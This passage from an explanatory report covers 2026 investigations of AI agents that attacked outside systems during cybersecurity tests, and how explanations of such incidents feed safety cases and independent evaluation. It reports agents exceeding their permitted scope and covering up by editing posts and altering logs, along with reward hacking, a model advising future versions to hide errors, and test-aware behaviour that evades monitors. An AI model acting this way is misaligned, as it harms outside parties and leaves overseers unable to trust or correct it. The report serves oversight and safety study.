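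AI searches can also miss whole incidents. Before its July announcement, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for affected runs and scanned about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered only while collecting material for METR. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's system after a configuration error had kept it from abandoning its task. It tried to abandon the task eight times over the whole run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, starting with a simple scan for web addresses and other signs of internet access. Such a scan flags every match, whatever reasoning the transcript contains. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, although the second stage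 still relied on an AI reader's judgement.

AI models also labelled most of the answers and reruns behind Anthropic's percentages, and its staff could not check every label by hand. The company advises more caution about individual percentages than about differences between conditions. Those differences could also be biased, though, because an edit that makes a scene look more real to the agent may also affect how the AI model labels the result.

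### Comparing the cases

In all three investigations, the explanation that held up was that the agents were pursuing the task they had been given. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it, AISI reached the same view of its agents, and the OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score. All three investigations also involved blocked tasks. Many of the OpenAI agents had impossible tasks, some of AISI's agents believed theirs had no legitimate solution, and two of the four Claude models had lost their practice targets. A blocked task is therefore a good candidate for a contributing cause, but AISI's runs with a workable task show that it isn't a necessary one.

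The agents in these cases had different ideas of what they were doing. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, Opus 4.7 wrote that its targets were real but included in the exercise, and the OpenAI agents wrote that their attack was out of scope. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but when someone challenged the agent in the British test, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. All the agents persisted at their tasks, but their reasoning varied so much that a remedy aimed at one kind, such as convincing agents that the internet is real, would not address the others.

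In an experiment relevant to the OpenAI incident, Anthropic built a much simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models through it. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more prone to reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that such training can lead to such attacks. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents acquired the tendency that way, since they were different models with a different training history.

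None of the three investigations can show how common this behaviour is. A useful measure would be how often runs ended in an attack when the agent had a blocked task, an open connection and instructions to attack something. Four incidents were found in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts did not combine these conditions. Investigators also start from the runs that went wrong, so a feature they find in each one, such as a long transcript or a remark about simulations, may be just as common in runs that went well. Every case comes from a cybersecurity test, usually with safeguards switched off, so the cases provide little evidence about agents doing ordinary work.

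Two of the three organisations, AISI and Anthropic, were also investigating their own systems or tests. AISI announced in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods of the attacks. Those transcripts could provide the missing comparison with runs in which similar agents met similar obstacles and stopped.

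## How explanations are used in safety assessment

Investigations like these take weeks of expert time, so their explanations should affect decisions. An explanation can change how confident assessors are that a test result will hold outside the test, how serious they consider an incident, which fix a developer chooses, and whether the developer releases a model or keeps training it.

### Decisions that depend on the cause

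If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests that resemble ordinary use, its true rate of harmful actions is probably below 0.3%, because with a higher rate it would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But if the model recognised 950 of the tests and behaved well in those because it thought someone was watching, only the other 50 show what it does when it thinks nobody is watching. After 50 clean results, the true rate could still be almost 6%, about twenty times the earlier limit.

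Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, cited in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness as one of three reasons for not relying on tests of a finished model. The second is that safety often depends as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model. The third is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

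Anthropic's withdrawn explanation shows that an incident can look different when it is attributed to a different cause. In July the company called its incidents closer to operational failures, and in September it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Both accounts described almost entirely the same actions by the models. An honest mistake about a simulation should matter mainly where a test environment is faulty, whereas reasoning biased towards finishing the task could do harm in many other places.

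The two accounts also call for different fixes. Closing the internet connection deals with an operational failure, but biased reasoning has to be reduced in the model itself. Anthropic found that extra training on appropriate boundaries did reduce it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives another example. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it found that the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination. If so, testing each change separately would not prevent a repeat.

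It is hard to find a public example of a developer releasing a model, or stopping its training, because of a tested explanation of its behaviour. The closest is a recent disagreement about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Part of the underlying question is how much of the company's faster progress was caused by its AI, but answering that would explain the company's progress rather than an agent's behaviour.

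### What METR wants investigators to find out

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (July 2026) outlines what outside investigators should establish. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the chance, rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly violates people's intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempted cover-ups.

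Some of its questions concern the scope and character of the behaviour. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed during the incident, and whether several copies of a model colluded. The earlier questions about deception and worse behaviour also belong to this group. Other questions concern root causes, including whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, what role training runs played, and whether the planned remedy is adequate.

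To answer these questions, METR asks for permission to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and the ability to run AI classifiers over the training data. A classifier could count how often similar incidents occurred. Investigators would also have to compare rewards, because an agent might have cheated in 1,000 training episodes without learning to cheat if cheating earned no more reward than honest work on the same tasks.

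For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changes. This is the same kind of test as moving the coin in CoinRun's training levels. It gives the strongest evidence on METR's list about where a behaviour came from, because it changes the training itself, but it would be expensive for a large model.

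METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was narrower. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI limited the period in scope to 7–13 July. METR's root-cause questions concern the topics that were excluded, such as earlier incidents in training. The investigators could therefore say a good deal about what the agents were trying to do, but much less about how they had come to behave that way.

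### The records an investigation needs

All of this requires that someone has kept the evidence. A year before the incidents of 2026, Ezell and colleagues drew on aviation and other industries where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Their framework distinguishes three kinds of cause.

System factors stay the same every time people use the agent. They include its training data, its learning method, its standing instructions and the program that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one case, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues stress that these are flaws in observable behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind.

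Each kind of cause is a hypothesis, and investigators need records to test it:

| Records | Examples | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, chain of thought, actions, times | What the agent saw, wrote and did, and in what order |
| System documents and access | Training methods, logs of changes, exact version, random seeds, access to the model | Whether a recent change contributed, and whether the behaviour recurs in a rerun |
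| Tool records | Permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after | Whether a tool failed or the agent had more access than it needed |

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. The public record shows that Copilot's filters missed both the instructions and the leak, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. In the first case Microsoft might need to mark more clearly where each piece of text comes from, but in the second that might not help. An outsider would need the model's chain of thought and the intermediate prompts to tell which happened.

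Such records can contain private messages and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that incident reports include edited logs, and that developers keep the complete logs to share with investigators on request. Developers should keep complete logs longer where an agent handles money or has access to users' accounts. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years after a detected violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Those rules concern customers, but incidents in Anthropic's own tests can also take longer than 30 days to find. Its staff found the January incident at least six months later, when 30-day records would have been deleted.

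The framework also relies on accurate logs, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had altered theirs. In October, METR argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

This framework covers more kinds of incident than METR's questions do, including attacks by outsiders, but it is less precise about motive. Investigators could put both an agent that misjudges a risk and one that knowingly defies its user under "decision-making". The framework also has no separate category for how a company is run, although an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe does. That omission matters in the current disputes. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general blaming an internal culture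 that puts growth ahead of safety. This claim could be true under any of the explanations of what the agents were trying to do.

### Explanations in safety cases

Developers can also use explanations before anything has gone wrong. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice of making safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

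OpenAI has applied the idea to training in a post called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. On 16 November it announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards, and said their work would complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement. "Subversion" here means that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. In slightly simplified form, the claims are:

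- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Only the claim about tests is close to an ordinary test score. The claim about training is causal, and some evidence already bears on it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Apollo and OpenAI have also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can come to favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions. Assessors need to know whether the notes come from a wish to please a grader or a wish to escape control.

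The claims also depend on one another. If a model's reasoning about subversion were undetectable, the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence that none had occurred. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

An explanation gives developers a reason to expect the same result in untested conditions, and some idea of where to expect a different one. The high rate of attacks in reruns of Claude Opus 4.7's incident is of little use to a developer by itself. The explanation is that the model assumed it had permission, which suggests stating prohibitions explicitly and testing whether the model still respects them many turns later.

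The obvious objection is that a wrong explanation gives false assurance. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of an explanation on which a model would do serious harm in 0.01% of its runs. If the explanation is wrong, the rate is 5%. The overall probability of harm in a run is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0051

or about 0.5%. That is some fifty times the rate that the assessor would give by taking the explanation for granted, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the explanation is wrong. Anthropic's July explanation was public for about six weeks before the company withdrew it, and anyone who had built a safety case on it would have had to start again.

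This is a good reason to treat an explanation as a claim that needs evidence, and to keep safeguards that would still work if the explanation were wrong. Relying on scores alone doesn't avoid the problem, because an assessor who assumes that a clean test result will carry over to ordinary use is also relying on an explanation, one that is unstated and untested.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research contributed to the card for GPT-5.6 Sol by assessing the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and comparing it with recent OpenAI models and earlier versions. Comparing versions can show when a behaviour appeared, which helps narrow down its cause, though many things change between versions.

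Findings about a model's internal activity could in principle support a safety case when several explanations fit its behaviour. Anthropic gave such findings little weight in its assessment of the summer's incidents. The interpretability company Goodfire will use them to monitor and debug training runs at OpenAI. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but helping a developer fix its models is different from telling the public whether they are safe.

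### Who sets the terms

A developer that explains its own model's behaviour has a stake in the conclusion and holds most of the evidence. Outsiders have therefore had to work on terms the companies agreed to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies supplied models and private information, then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report differed in what the reviewers saw and what Anthropic removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. For the review of automated research, METR also saw extensive internal data. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential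 RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a serious argument, but the redactions mean that readers must trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR did at least have the right to say when redactions affected its conclusions.

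Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have also begun working inside the companies. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-member team has company hardware and office space. OpenAI's arrangements followed a month later, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one in detail.

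| Evaluator | What its staff may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its assessments, without prior approval; Anthropic may redact only narrow categories such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Data, code and model versions relevant to agreed claims; employees selected by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
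| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |

METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three access levels. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators at the middle level may publish without Anthropic's approval, but those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need it.

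METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample model versions, rollouts and monitoring records. METR needs this kind of evidence to answer its root-cause questions. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. In its proposal, METR said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

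Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an investigator what to look for. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of the promise but welcomes them because OpenAI runs them voluntarily and the partners are credible.

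Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. These disclosures help readers tell a restricted investigation from a complete one, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering its computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. But it directly pays the consultancy Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, and *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the two already run a joint business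 group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The restriction on publishing Transluce's results may be the most serious one for anyone who wants to explain incidents like the summer's. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish what they find about it. OpenAI also used the main model behind the Hugging Face attack only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model tended to mount such attacks, it would give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee but have to leave them out of the public report.
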